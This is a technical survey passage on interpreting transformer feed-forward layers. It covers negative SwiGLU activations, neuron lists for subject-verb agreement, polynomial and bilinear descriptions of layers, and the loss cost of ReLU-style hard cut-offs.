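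The models seem to come to depend on these negative activations during training. In Pythia 1.4B, the same change to the same 5% of neurons harmed grammar more at later checkpoints, as the neurons' pre-activations moved further from a bell curve. This may help explain why Luo and colleagues' SiLU models became less sparse with more training data. But grammar doesn't require negative activations in general, since ReLU models such as OPT cannot use them and must handle the same constructions in some other way.

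### Two input directions

A SwiGLU neuron's activation, SiLU(g·x)(u·x), can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron can add its output vector on one token and subtract it just as strongly on another.

Gerstner and Schütze illustrate this with a neuron for which "fires on review" would be a poor description. Its gate responds when the next word is likely to be a verb, and its projection and output vector both point towards the word "review". If a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens whatever the model already has along that direction, making "review" more likely if it was already likely and less likely if it was not. If the gate is slightly negative, SiLU is negative too and the neuron does the opposite.

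The sign of an activation is also arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both u and the output vector makes every positive activation negative without changing the neuron's behaviour. An automated test that counts only positive activations as firing, like the one Ye and colleagues used, can therefore give different scores to two models that compute the same function.

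Shabalin and Piotrowski deal with this by treating every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. In Gemma 3 4B, strong activations nearly always have a positive gate, and the projection is positive about as often as negative. For a large positive gate value, GELU and SiLU are close to a straight line, so the activation is approximately

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼[((g + u)·x)² − ((u − g)·x)²]

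The neuron thus responds positively to inputs along g + u and negatively to inputs along u − g. In these models, g and u are nearly perpendicular and similar in length, so these two directions are also nearly perpendicular, and there is little reason to expect one sentence to describe both. A list of the strongest activations regardless of sign would mix two unrelated sets of examples.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) kept only the sign of each SwiGLU activation on single tokens, discarding its size. Using a list of 175 concepts, it found that the signs still carried readable information about concepts.

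### A neuron that promotes "again"

Splitting a neuron in two covers the cases where its gate is positive, but a neuron can also do something recognisable when its gate is negative. *GLUScope*, the tool that shows separate examples for each sign combination, describes one such neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a SwiGLU model. Its output vector points towards the word "again", and both of its input directions point away from that word.

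The tool's examples come from running the model on about 20 million tokens and keeping the 16 strongest for each combination. A positive activation makes "again" more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

| Gate | Projection | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 15% with the next row | More likely | No clear pattern |
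| Negative | Positive | 15% with the previous row | Less likely | No clear pattern |
| Positive | Negative | 67.7% | Less likely | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead" |
| Negative | Negative | 17.3% | More likely | Where "again" fits, as after "once" |

When both values are negative, "again" is already a plausible prediction for the next word, and the neuron makes it more likely. This is the easiest of the four cases to describe, and it fits the neuron's weights. It can't occur with a ReLU gate, which returns zero for negative inputs.

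The usual list of top examples would not include this case. The neuron's activations reach 3.48 when both values are positive and −5.12 when only the projection is negative, but never exceed 1.58 when both are negative. The strongest positive examples include "door" before "often" and the end of "volcanoes" before "body", which have no obvious connection with "again". A researcher looking at these examples would probably conclude that the neuron has no clear meaning.

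The value of 1.58 also shows that a negative gate doesn't always mean a negligible activation. For a negative input, SiLU's output is at most 0.28 in size, so the projection must have been −5.7 or lower. This is only one neuron, and the researchers picked it because its weights looked interesting, so it is unclear how many others behave like this.

### Keeping only the largest activations

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how well a layer can be approximated by its strongest activations alone. For each token, they kept between 32 and 128 activations with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 neurons per layer, the fraction of variance unexplained was above 1, meaning that the approximation was worse than a constant vector. The model's predictions also changed a lot.

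The researchers suspect the error was so large because Gemma 3 normalises the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream. They trained a linear map to correct each shortened layer's output. With this correction, the model's predicted probabilities stayed closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the layers, although the transcoders still reproduced the layers' output vectors much more accurately.

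Much of the error in the output vector therefore makes little difference to the model's predictions on average. But the correction is part of the description, and for vectors of 2,560 entries it has about 6.6 million numbers per layer, though these are the same for every token. It was also trained directly for accurate predictions, which favours it over any transcoder that learned only to reproduce the layer. And an average over web text gives little weight to the constructions on which the change to the Wasserstein neurons did the most damage.

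Another of their experiments suggests that weaker activations contain information that the strongest ones don't. They took 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "prime factors", and trained classifiers to detect each one from a few neurons in the first six layers. With eight neurons from the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, a classifier ranked a passage with the phrase above one without it 99% of the time. But when they took the best single neuron for each phrase, the passage that activated it most contained the phrase in almost none of the 1,500 cases, compared with 76% for transcoder features.

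### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues present the strongest case that a short list of neurons can be enough. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in which removing negative gate values damaged grammar. Their main task was subject-verb agreement. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have", not "has". The metric m is the model's pre-softmax score for the correct verb minus its pre-softmax score for the incorrect one.

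They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on m, not by the size of their activations. For each of 300 sentences x, they used a matching sentence x′ with the subject's number changed, such as "The secretary near the cars". A neuron with activation v gets the score

(v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

The first factor is how much the neuron's activation depends on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the second is how strongly that activation affects the choice of verb. A neuron with a small activation can therefore rank high if its effect is large, while one that always fires strongly gets a score near zero.

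The ordinary slope ∂m/∂v is unreliable in a deep network because it describes only tiny changes. Integrated gradients, an established remedy, averages the slope over several steps between x′ and x. Arora and colleagues compared integrated gradients with RelP, which computes the slope while holding constant the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step and the sigmoid inside SiLU.

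With the sigmoid held constant, each gated neuron is a product of two linear functions, so multiplying the input by the slope gives twice the activation, as in a ReGLU layer. RelP therefore halves the slope at each such product so that the scores add up to the quantity being explained. In the tests on eight models in *RelP* (2025), the method predicted the effect of actually replacing activations more accurately than a standard slope-based estimate, especially for the outputs of feed-forward layers.

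The researchers then kept the highest-ranked units, set the others to their averages, and plotted faithfulness against the number of units kept. They did the same for the reverse check, completeness, which is ideally 0. They compared the neurons with features from sparse autoencoders and with the entries of the layers' output vectors, the attention outputs and the residual stream.

With integrated gradients, selections of neurons were about 100 times smaller than selections from the layers' output vectors with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than selections of autoencoder features. RelP closed this gap. Around 100 neurons had a large effect on the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Those 200 are less than 0.05% of the model's roughly 459,000 feed-forward neurons, even though a neuron selected at two positions in the sentence is counted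 twice. Neurons also compared well with autoencoder features in two Gemma 2 models.

If anything, this comparison favours the autoencoders, because the selection could include a single unit containing everything that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct, even though nobody can say what that unit means.

However, a mechanism with few neurons can still involve many connections. When the researchers started from 1,000 neurons and also selected the connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

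Negative activations are common in these lists. In a second study, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model trained to follow instructions for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, such as neurons for Texas or for naming a capital. Thirteen of the 23 contributed through negative activations. Rescaling the activation of just one of these 13 made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of 50 similar questions. A list restricted to positive activations would have left this neuron out.

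A neuron's positive and negative activations can also have quite different meanings. One neuron that matters for agreement activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they", and positively on what seem to be plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

### How both results can be true

About 200 neurons can explain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and removing the negative gate values of 4,600 neurons lowers the same model's accuracy to near chance on a test that includes subject-verb agreement. These results are compatible, mainly because the two experiments treat the remaining neurons differently.

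Arora and colleagues fix each neuron outside their list at its average. A neuron whose gate is usually slightly negative therefore keeps its usual contribution, whereas Kong and colleagues set it to zero. If the averages come from the same set of sentences, as the paper's definition suggests, they also preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as a determiner followed by a noun and a preposition. The selected neurons then only have to supply what distinguishes a singular subject from a plural one. When Arora and colleagues set the other neurons to zero instead, neurons were still the most compact of the units they compared, but that doesn't show that the same 200 neurons would be enough.

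The averages also lengthen the description. Each layer's average contributions sum to one vector of 4,096 numbers, so the 32 layers need about 131,000 numbers for each position in the sentence. This is far shorter than a list of all the neurons but much longer than the names of 200 neurons.

The two experiments also differ in what they remove, as well as in their models and tests. Zhang and colleagues could drop 70% of LLaMA-2's neurons on each token with a performance loss of about 1%, while removing the negative side of 40% of Llama 3.1's most ordinary neurons lowered scores on the non-grammatical tests by more than 10 points. Zhang and colleagues dropped only neurons with small contributions, whereas Kong and colleagues removed every negative gate value in the chosen neurons, however large the projection that multiplied it. For example, a gate value of −0.2 and a projection of −8 give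 an activation of 1.6, which is large enough to matter.

Some of the damage to grammar therefore probably comes from treating a SiLU gate like a ReLU gate rather than from omitting small activations. A list of neurons chosen by the absolute value of the whole product should lose less than the grammar scores suggest. A list chosen by estimated effect could include a Wasserstein neuron with a negative gate if that neuron mattered for the choice of verb. Neither paper appears to check whether the neurons selected for subject-verb agreement include Wasserstein neurons.

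Even a perfect list of neurons for agreement would cover only the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Another construction or a question about state capitals needs another list, and a neuron that contributes nothing to one task may be essential to another. Researchers could measure how much a general rule loses by keeping the largest products on every token, holding the rest at their averages, and running the model on TSE.

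## Can a polynomial describe a layer whose neurons are not sparse?

A list of neurons is a short description of a layer only if few neurons matter. A polynomial in the layer's inputs has no terms for individual neurons, so it could be short even when every neuron is active. A quadratic formula exactly describes a bilinear layer, which has no activation function. It approximates an ordinary layer, and this approximation has worked well on images of digits but much less well in language models.

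### Fitting one formula to the whole layer

Belrose and Rigg begin with the linear formula Bx + c that has the smallest average squared error,

E‖FF(x) − (Bx + c)‖²

Ordinary least squares gives the solution:

B = Cov[FF(x), x] Cov[x]⁻¹ and c = E[FF(x)] − B E[x]

One could estimate these averages by running the model on text. Belrose and Rigg calculate them from the weights instead, by assuming that the inputs follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a known mean and covariance. Each pre-activation zᵢ = kᵢ·x + bᵢ is a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is normal too. Stein's lemma, a standard result about normal variables, then gives the covariance between a neuron's activation and any input xⱼ:

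Cov[f(zᵢ), xⱼ] = Cov[zᵢ, xⱼ] · E[f′(zᵢ)]

The activation function appears only in the last factor, which is an average over a single variable. When we substitute this into the solution for B, the covariance of the inputs cancels:

B = Σᵢ E[f′(zᵢ)] vᵢkᵢᵀ

ReLU has a slope of 1 when the neuron fires and 0 when it doesn't, so E[f′(zᵢ)] is the probability that neuron i fires. The exact formula near one input sums the same rank-one matrices over only the active neurons. The best linear formula for the whole layer is therefore the average of the local formulas. In the earlier three-neuron example, standard normal inputs make the neurons fire with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.24, so B has rows (0.74, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.74).

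To fit a quadratic formula, Belrose and Rigg add every product xⱼxₖ as an extra input and solve the same kind of least-squares problem. This requires averages such as E[f(zᵢ)xⱼxₖ], which they prove also reduce to averages over zᵢ alone. The theorem also covers gated layers and polynomials of higher degree.

In a plain layer with normally distributed inputs, the best quadratic approximation replaces each neuron's activation function with the parabola that fits it best. We can therefore write the approximation using the layer's own weights and three numbers per neuron, which is no shorter than the layer itself.

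### One neuron, worked through

If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation z is standard normal, the best linear approximation to its output is 0.399 + 0.5z. The slope is the probability that z is positive, and the intercept is the average output, 1/√(2π). The output has a variance of 0.341 and the line has a variance of 0.25, so the line leaves 0.091, or 27% of the output's variance, unexplained.

| Activation function | Slope | Intercept | Unexplained by the line | Unexplained by the best quadratic |
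|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.5 | 0.399 | 26.7% | 3.3% |
| GELU | 0.5 | 0.282 | 27.7% | 1.8% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 0.207 | 20.1% | 0.5% |

The slopes are equal because f(z) − f(−z) = z for all three functions. Each function is the line z/2 plus a symmetric curve, which for ReLU is |z|/2. A parabola can approximate the symmetric curve quite well, but a straight line can't. The best quadratic for ReLU is 0.199 + 0.5z + 0.199z².

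ReLU's sharp corner therefore does little damage when the neuron fires half of the time. The fit gets much worse if we shift the pre-activations down so that the neuron fires less often:

| Inputs on which the ReLU neuron fires | Unexplained by the line | Unexplained by the best quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27% | 3% |
| 10% | 73% | 32% |
| 1% | 95% | 78% |

A parabola can't stay near zero for most inputs and then rise steeply for a few. A smooth cut-off doesn't solve this problem. With the pre-activations of the neuron in the 10% row, a parabola leaves about 33% of GELU unexplained, slightly more than for ReLU. Sparsity thus shortens a list of active neurons but makes a low-degree polynomial less accurate.

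### Handwritten digits

Belrose and Rigg tested their method on a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained to classify handwritten digits from MNIST. They modelled the images as a mixture of normal distributions, one for each digit. On samples from this mixture, a quadratic explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

Belrose and Rigg could not calculate this quadratic entirely in closed form, because an image with 784 pixels has 307,720 products of pixels, and the exact solution for the mixture requires a matrix with about 95 billion entries. They started from the solution for standard normal inputs, which is much easier to compute, and improved it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture.

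During training, the linear formula's error began to rise sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept rising until about step 4,000. The quadratic's error stayed nearly constant during the sharpest part of this rise, so the network was becoming less linear while a quadratic still described it almost as well as before.

One experiment tested whether the fit captures something the network uses by removing from the test images the ten directions in pixel space that affect the linear formula's output, starting with the most important. Removing four brought the network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten brought it close to chance, although people could still read the digits. The linear formula therefore predicts how the network fails on altered images, which is stronger evidence that it describes the network than a good fit on typical images.

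### Language models

Belrose and Rigg did not test a language model. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted the best linear formula to each of the 12 feed-forward layers in GPT-2, Pythia-160m and llama-160m. Whipp used the inputs that the layers receive on Wikipedia text, so the results don't depend on assuming that the inputs are normally distributed.

The share of variance explained ranged from 22% to 99.6% and often differed greatly between neighbouring layers. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use GELU and have the same width and depth, but a linear formula explained 95% of the variance in GPT-2's second layer and only 45% in Pythia's. The activation function alone therefore doesn't determine how linear a trained layer is.

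Whipp then added a quadratic part made of 16 products of linear functions. The median gain was less than one percentage point and the largest was 13 points. This is strong evidence against a very short quadratic formula for these layers, but weak evidence against quadratics in general, because the added part has only about 38,000 parameters and a general quadratic has 227 million coefficients. The best quadratic for normal inputs may also need a separate square for every neuron.

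A high share of explained variance can also be misleading. A linear formula explained 99.6% of the variance in the output of GPT-2's third layer, but only 16% for the median entry of the output vector, because one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. In llama-160m, a linear formula explained 96% of the variance in the first layer, but replacing the layer with it raised perplexity from about 41 to about 117. Adding the 16 products to the formula lowered perplexity to about 84, although it raised the explained variance by only 0.2 percentage points.

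Replacing a layer with a linear formula does less harm in larger GPT-2 models. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced one layer at a time and measured the effect on perplexity. Perplexity rose by 0.4% to 3.7% in GPT-2 Large and by 1.9% to 513% in Pythia-2.8B, where the first layer was by far the most sensitive. A small rise doesn't prove that the formula is accurate, because a model may not depend much on any single layer. For example, removing the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small raised perplexity by only 17%.

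Balogh found that most of the harm from replacing a layer with a linear formula came from a small minority of positions in the text. Words that needed the full layer in one set of Wikipedia articles were no more likely than others to need it in a second set, so a description can't simply add a list of exceptional words to the formula.

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026), Balogh took the tokens in GPT-2 Small for which the linear formula was least accurate and fitted polynomials of degree two to seven to the remaining error. The polynomials explained at most 6% of that error in the tenth layer and 26% in the twelfth. Balogh suggests that the layer makes on/off decisions that smooth polynomials can't fit.

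That explanation fits the calculation for rarely firing neurons, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Balogh first reduced the 768 inputs to 50 directions, which may have removed information the layer uses. There may also have been too little data to fit the higher-degree polynomials. A general cubic in 50 variables has 23,426 coefficients per output, and if the fit used the top tenth of 100,000 tokens, only about 7,000 were available for training. No one seems to have fitted a full quadratic to a language model's layer and then measured the model's performance with the quadratic replacing the layer.

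### Bilinear layers

A different approach is to build the model so that a quadratic is exact. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without an activation function:

FF(x) = Σᵢ (gᵢ·x)(uᵢ·x) vᵢ

Almost every neuron contributes on every token, so a list of active neurons would cover the whole layer. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, describe the layer through its outputs instead. They choose an output direction r, such as the one that raises the score of a particular word, and write the output along it as

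r·FF(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σᵢ (r·vᵢ) gᵢuᵢᵀ

The entries of Q for xⱼxₖ and xₖxⱼ multiply the same product, so we can replace both with their average. This makes Q symmetric, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular eigenvectors eⱼ with eigenvalues λⱼ:

xᵀQx = λ₁(e₁·x)² + λ₂(e₂·x)² + …

Each term depends on the input along only one direction. Keeping all the terms reproduces the output exactly, and dropping those with small eigenvalues gives a shorter, approximate formula.

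Suppose x₁ is 1 after a negation such as "not", x₂ is 1 when a negative word such as "bad" is likely, and the output should be nonzero only when both are 1. The product x₁x₂ does this. Its symmetric matrix has eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalues ½ and −½. Each eigenvector contributes its eigenvalue times the square of its dot product with the input. For the input (1, 0), the contributions are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. For (1, 1), they are 1 and 0.

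Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on TinyStories. It raises the probability of words such as "good" after a negation when the model would otherwise favour negative words. Its two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. With only the terms for these two eigenvalues, the formula correlated at 0.76 with the real feature on tokens where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how common such circuits are.

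Another test had a known answer. A digit classifier had to detect whether an image was similar to either a particular "1" or its negative. Q had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed the required similarity. For ordinary digit recognition, keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit barely reduced accuracy.

In three bilinear language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders. For most features, an approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the real activations. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained, and these correlations include only tokens on which the feature is active. Training an autoencoder for 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed.

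Using two eigenvectors per feature does not shorten the description of the whole layer. The TinyStories model has 2,048 neurons per layer, each with two input directions and one output direction. An autoencoder with 2,048 features and two eigenvectors for each has as many directions. The benefits are that each piece may correspond to a recognisable feature and the formula for any one feature is short.

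The formulas also become unwieldy when layers are stacked. Two bilinear layers in a row form a polynomial of degree four, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with the number of layers.

### Getting a quadratic layer into a language model

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that no exact formula of this kind exists for gated layers that keep their activation function. Researchers therefore have to train a bilinear model or convert an existing model into one. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually lowering β in its activation function, x·σ(βx), from 1 to 0, where the function is linear. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for just as long with SiLU, and the gap was still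 shrinking.

Training a model with bilinear layers from the start seems to raise the loss less. In Pearce and colleagues' small TinyStories models, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers, 1.332 with ReGLU and 1.321 with SwiGLU after training on the same amount of data. After the same training time, the three were practically equal. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* also reports almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers in models with about 500 million parameters.

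Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, try to remove the remaining gap with a gate function called signed quadratic shrink, or SQS. In the version they tested, it is

f(x) = (x − 0.01 sgn(x)) / (1 + 0.5|x|)

where sgn(x) is 1 for zero and positive x and −1 for negative x. The gate is almost a straight line near zero and levels off towards 2 or −2 for large inputs. It treats positive and negative inputs alike, so it does not make neurons silent. These are the final losses for gated layers with each function:

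| Gate function | TinyStories | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.9021 | 0.1305 | 0.5322 |
| GELU | 1.9061 | 0.0680 | 0.3599 |
| SiLU (SwiGLU) | 1.9042 | 0.0728 | 0.3605 |
| None (bilinear) | 1.9065 | 0.1431 | 0.5672 |
| SQS | 1.9020 | 0.0834 | 0.3890 |

On the two image tasks, SQS clearly improves on the bilinear layer but not on GELU or SwiGLU, although the paper's text says SQS had the lowest loss on MNIST. On TinyStories, all five losses are within 0.005 of each other, which is too close to rank the functions without repeated runs.

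Abohwo and Mosen calculate eigenvectors from the weights as if the layer had no gate function. The most important ones had cosine similarities of at least 0.95 with those of a bilinear layer. Unlike a bilinear layer's eigenvectors, however, they don't give the layer's output exactly. Doubling a bilinear neuron's input multiplies its output by four, while an SQS neuron's output grows only 2.4 times when its gate input rises from 4 to 8. Abohwo and Mosen don't measure how much of the output the eigenvectors explain, so the only evidence that this description is faithful is their similarity to a bilinear layer's eigenvectors.

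### Whole-layer formulas and lists of active neurons

For one output direction of a plain ReLU layer with 768 inputs, describing each active neuron takes 768 input weights and one number for its effect along that direction (ignoring biases). Describing the same direction with a polynomial takes 768 entries and one eigenvalue for each eigenvector. A formula with 20 eigenvectors is therefore as long as a list of 20 active neurons, but the formula applies to every input, while the list is exact only near the input it was made for.

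The full quadratic part has 295,296 coefficients per output, which is as many numbers as it takes to list 384 ReLU neurons. For a ReLU layer with 3,072 neurons, a list of the neurons active on one token is therefore shorter than the quadratic part whenever sparsity is above 87.5%. A bilinear layer with the same number of weights has 2,048 neurons, nearly all of them active. Listing them for one output direction takes about 3.1 million numbers, roughly ten times as many as the quadratic that describes the layer exactly.

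The advantage disappears if we want all 768 outputs. Each eigenvector per output adds about 590,000 numbers, so with eight per output the formula is as long as the layer's 4.7 million weights. A quadratic is a short description of the whole layer only if fewer than eight eigenvectors per output are enough, or if many outputs share the same ones.

A polynomial can fit a ReLU layer well on average and still miss most of what its rarely active neurons contribute. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that fire on half of inputs and 1,000 that fire on 1% of inputs, with independent normal pre-activations of variance 1 and output vectors of length 1 in independent directions. The best quadratic leaves 3.8% of the layer's variance unexplained, compared with 3.3% without the rare neurons, but it misses 78% of the variance that the rare neurons contribute. A list of active neurons, by contrast, would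 include each rare neuron whenever it fired.

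## What does a hard cut-off cost in capability?

A list of active neurons can be both short and exact only if most neurons output zero, so it matters how much a hard cut-off worsens a model's text prediction. In otherwise identical language models, replacing a smooth activation function with its hard counterpart raised the loss by 0.6% to 3.5%. Models with a hard cut-off often differ from the standard design in other ways too. Some have no gate, and some train under a penalty that makes them sparser. These changes also worsen prediction, and published comparisons often don't separate the effects.

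### The case that ReLU costs almost nothing

Mirzadeh and colleagues, at Apple, argued in 2023 that replacing ReLU in language models had brought very little benefit. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text with four versions of x·σ(βx): SiLU (β = 1), an approximation of GELU (β = 1.7), β = 8, and ReLU. OPT has plain layers, so the runs differ only in the activation function. The four models performed about equally well, and sparsity rose with β. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect slightly longer training to close the gap where a smooth function did slightly better.

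The agreement among the three smooth versions is less informative than it looks, because a plain layer can turn one β into another by rescaling its weights. Changing β therefore affects where training starts but not what the layer can compute, and only the switch to ReLU reduces what it can compute.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also converted existing models. They replaced GELU in Falcon 7B and SiLU in Llama 7B with ReLU, then fine-tuned both on 30 billion tokens. In a further version, fine-tuned on 50 billion tokens, they added a ReLU after each normalisation step, so the vectors entering the attention and feed-forward layers contain zeros too.

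| Model | Zeros among the neurons | Average accuracy on nine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B, original | 1% | 66.8% |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU | 94% | 65.2% |
| Falcon 7B, ReLU also after normalisation | 95% | 64.8% |
| Llama 7B, original | 0% | 68.4% |
| Llama 7B, ReLU | 62% | 67.1% |
| Llama 7B, ReLU also after normalisation | 65% | 66.4% |

Falcon's largest drop, from 74.5% to 69.2%, was on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Its score on factual questions from TriviaQA didn't change. For Llama, the paper lists a fall from 69.9% to 55.2% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but the 69.9% is probably a misprint. The original model's average of 68.4% implies a HellaSwag score of about 56%.

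It is hard to say how much of the drop is due to ReLU, because some of it may come from the fine-tuning itself, which lasted only 3% to 5% as long as Llama's original training and used different data. When Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned separate versions of Llama with SiLU, GELU and ReLU, all three scored between 34% and 36% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, which suggests that ReLU was not the main problem. The same test on Falcon is uninformative, because its scores of 26% to 28% are barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A converted model also keeps most of what it learned with a smooth function, so conversion experiments don't measure how much capability a model loses by training with ReLU from the start.

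Falcon became much sparser than Llama because the pre-activations barely changed during fine-tuning, and many of Llama's started slightly above zero. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore tried ReLU(x − 1), which in effect gives every neuron a bias of −1. They expected this to silence about 95% of Llama's neurons. It made the model much sparser, with about the same accuracy as ordinary ReLU.

They also found that ReLU models reuse neurons from one token to the next. In OPT 6.7B, only about 3% of neurons fire on any one token, and about half did not fire at all during the first 150 tokens of a text. If each token activated a random 3%, only about 1% would still be unused. Some of the unused neurons may be dead, but a single list of the neurons that fire during the passage is still far shorter than 150 separate lists, one for each token.

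### The cut-off by itself

Later studies trained matched models from scratch and reported the loss, which usually shows small differences more clearly than task accuracy does. The table compares results from Shvetsov and colleagues, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Sakana AI and NVIDIA), and *Stochastic activations* (Meta).

| Models | Loss, smooth | Loss, hard | Increase |
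|---|---|---|---|
| Shvetsov, 124 million parameters, GELU and ReLU | 3.260 | 3.290 | 0.9% |
| Shvetsov, the same with both functions squared | 3.233 | 3.251 | 0.6% |
| Sakana AI and NVIDIA, 1.5 billion, gated, SiLU and ReLU | 2.240 | 2.255 | 0.7% |
| Meta, 1.5 billion, gated, SiLU and ReLU | 2.122 | 2.161 | 1.8% |
| Meta, 3 billion, gated, SiLU and ReLU | 1.974 | 2.043 | 3.5% |

The hard cut-off made the loss worse in every pair. In the Sakana AI and NVIDIA comparison, average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.4% with ReLU and 47.1% with SiLU. In Meta's larger models, the average benchmark score was 0.486 with ReLU and 0.515 with SiLU, a difference that does not seem negligible.

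The Meta researchers also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with hybrid functions. With SiLU for negative inputs and ReLU's straight line for positive ones, its loss was 1.980, close to the pure SiLU model's. With zero for negative inputs and SiLU's curve for positive ones, its loss was 2.033, close to the pure ReLU model's. Nearly all of ReLU's extra loss therefore comes from outputting zero for negative inputs.

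The small negative outputs that ReLU removes might carry useful information, as the grammar experiments of Kong and colleagues suggest for models trained with SiLU. ReLU also blocks the gradient for negative inputs, so neurons can die, meaning that they stop learning. The Meta researchers found many neurons in their ReLU models whose gate weights had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, would do this to neurons that no longer receive a gradient. Such neurons were absent when the model trained with SiLU first.

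### Training with SiLU and running with ReLU

If the main problem is the missing gradient, a model could train with a smooth function and switch to ReLU afterwards. The Meta researchers' method makes the switch gradually. When a pre-activation is negative, the model applies SiLU with probability p and outputs zero the rest of the time. This lets the model adapt to exact zeros while neurons with negative pre-activations still receive a gradient some of the time. For the last 5% of training, the model uses only ReLU.

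| Training | Function when run | Zeros (1.5 billion) | Loss (1.5 billion) | Loss (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU | SiLU | almost 0% | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU | ReLU | 94.8% | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mixture with p = 0.3, then ReLU | ReLU | 88.5% | 2.138 | 1.992 |
| Random mixture with p = 0.5, then ReLU | ReLU | 86.5% | 2.144 | 1.994 |

With p = 0.3, the method removes about three fifths of ReLU's extra loss in the smaller model and three quarters in the larger one. The larger model's average benchmark score rises from 0.486 to 0.509, compared with 0.515 for SiLU. The finished models have exact zeros, like ordinary ReLU models, so most of ReLU's disadvantage in these experiments came from training with it, not from limits on what a ReLU layer can compute.

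The final phase with ReLU is essential. Without it, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the random mixture had a loss of 2.257 when run with ReLU, far worse than a model trained with ReLU from the start. The random mixture also matters, because training with SiLU and switching to ReLU for the last 5% gave a sparse model that wasn't competitive.

The model trained with the mixture performs better than the one trained with ordinary ReLU, but its exact description is longer. Each layer of the 1.5-billion-parameter model has 8,960 neurons, of which about 470 are active on an average token after ordinary ReLU training and about 1,030 after training with the mixture. Some of the ordinary model's sparsity presumably came from dead neurons, so preventing neuron death lengthens the list of active neurons for each token.

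### Squaring, clipping and normalisation

In Shvetsov and colleagues' small language model, squaring the activation function lowered the loss more than the hard cut-off raised it. Squared ReLU had a loss of 3.251, compared with 3.260 for ordinary GELU, although squared GELU did better still. Squaring also produced extremely large activations. In the run with the largest ones, second-layer activations had a range of 1,055, compared with 42 for ordinary ReLU.

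Limiting squared ReLU's activations to 50 lowered the loss to 3.236, almost the same as squared GELU's 3.233. Squared GELU might also improve with a limit, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the hard cut-off seems to reduce capability very little here. The formula near an input is still exact with the limit, which only adds one more flat boundary for each neuron, at a pre-activation of about 7, beyond which the neuron's contribution is constant.

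The loss in capability from ReLU also depends on normalisation, so a loss measured in one architecture may not apply to another. *ReLU's Revival* removed LayerNorm from language models and found that ReLU then gave a perplexity 8.2% better than GELU's. With GELU, the early layers made poor use of their attention heads. But when Shvetsov and colleagues trained an image classifier with squared ReLU and no normalisation, its accuracy fell to chance.

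### Giving up the gate

*Training nGPT*, by two NVIDIA researchers, has the largest recent comparison between SwiGLU and squared ReLU. Its models keep their weight and activation vectors at a fixed length and divide each feed-forward layer into experts. The squared ReLU models had a higher loss at all six sizes:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Extra training loss | Extra validation loss |
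|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 0.42% | 0.38% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 0.63% | 0.64% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 0.50% | 0.49% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 0.69% | 0.65% |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 0.92% | 0.94% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 0.99% | 0.82% |

Making up a 1% difference in loss through more training takes about 20% more compute, because loss in these models is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.054. The researchers estimate 20% to 25%. SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, so they put its net advantage at 15% to 20%.

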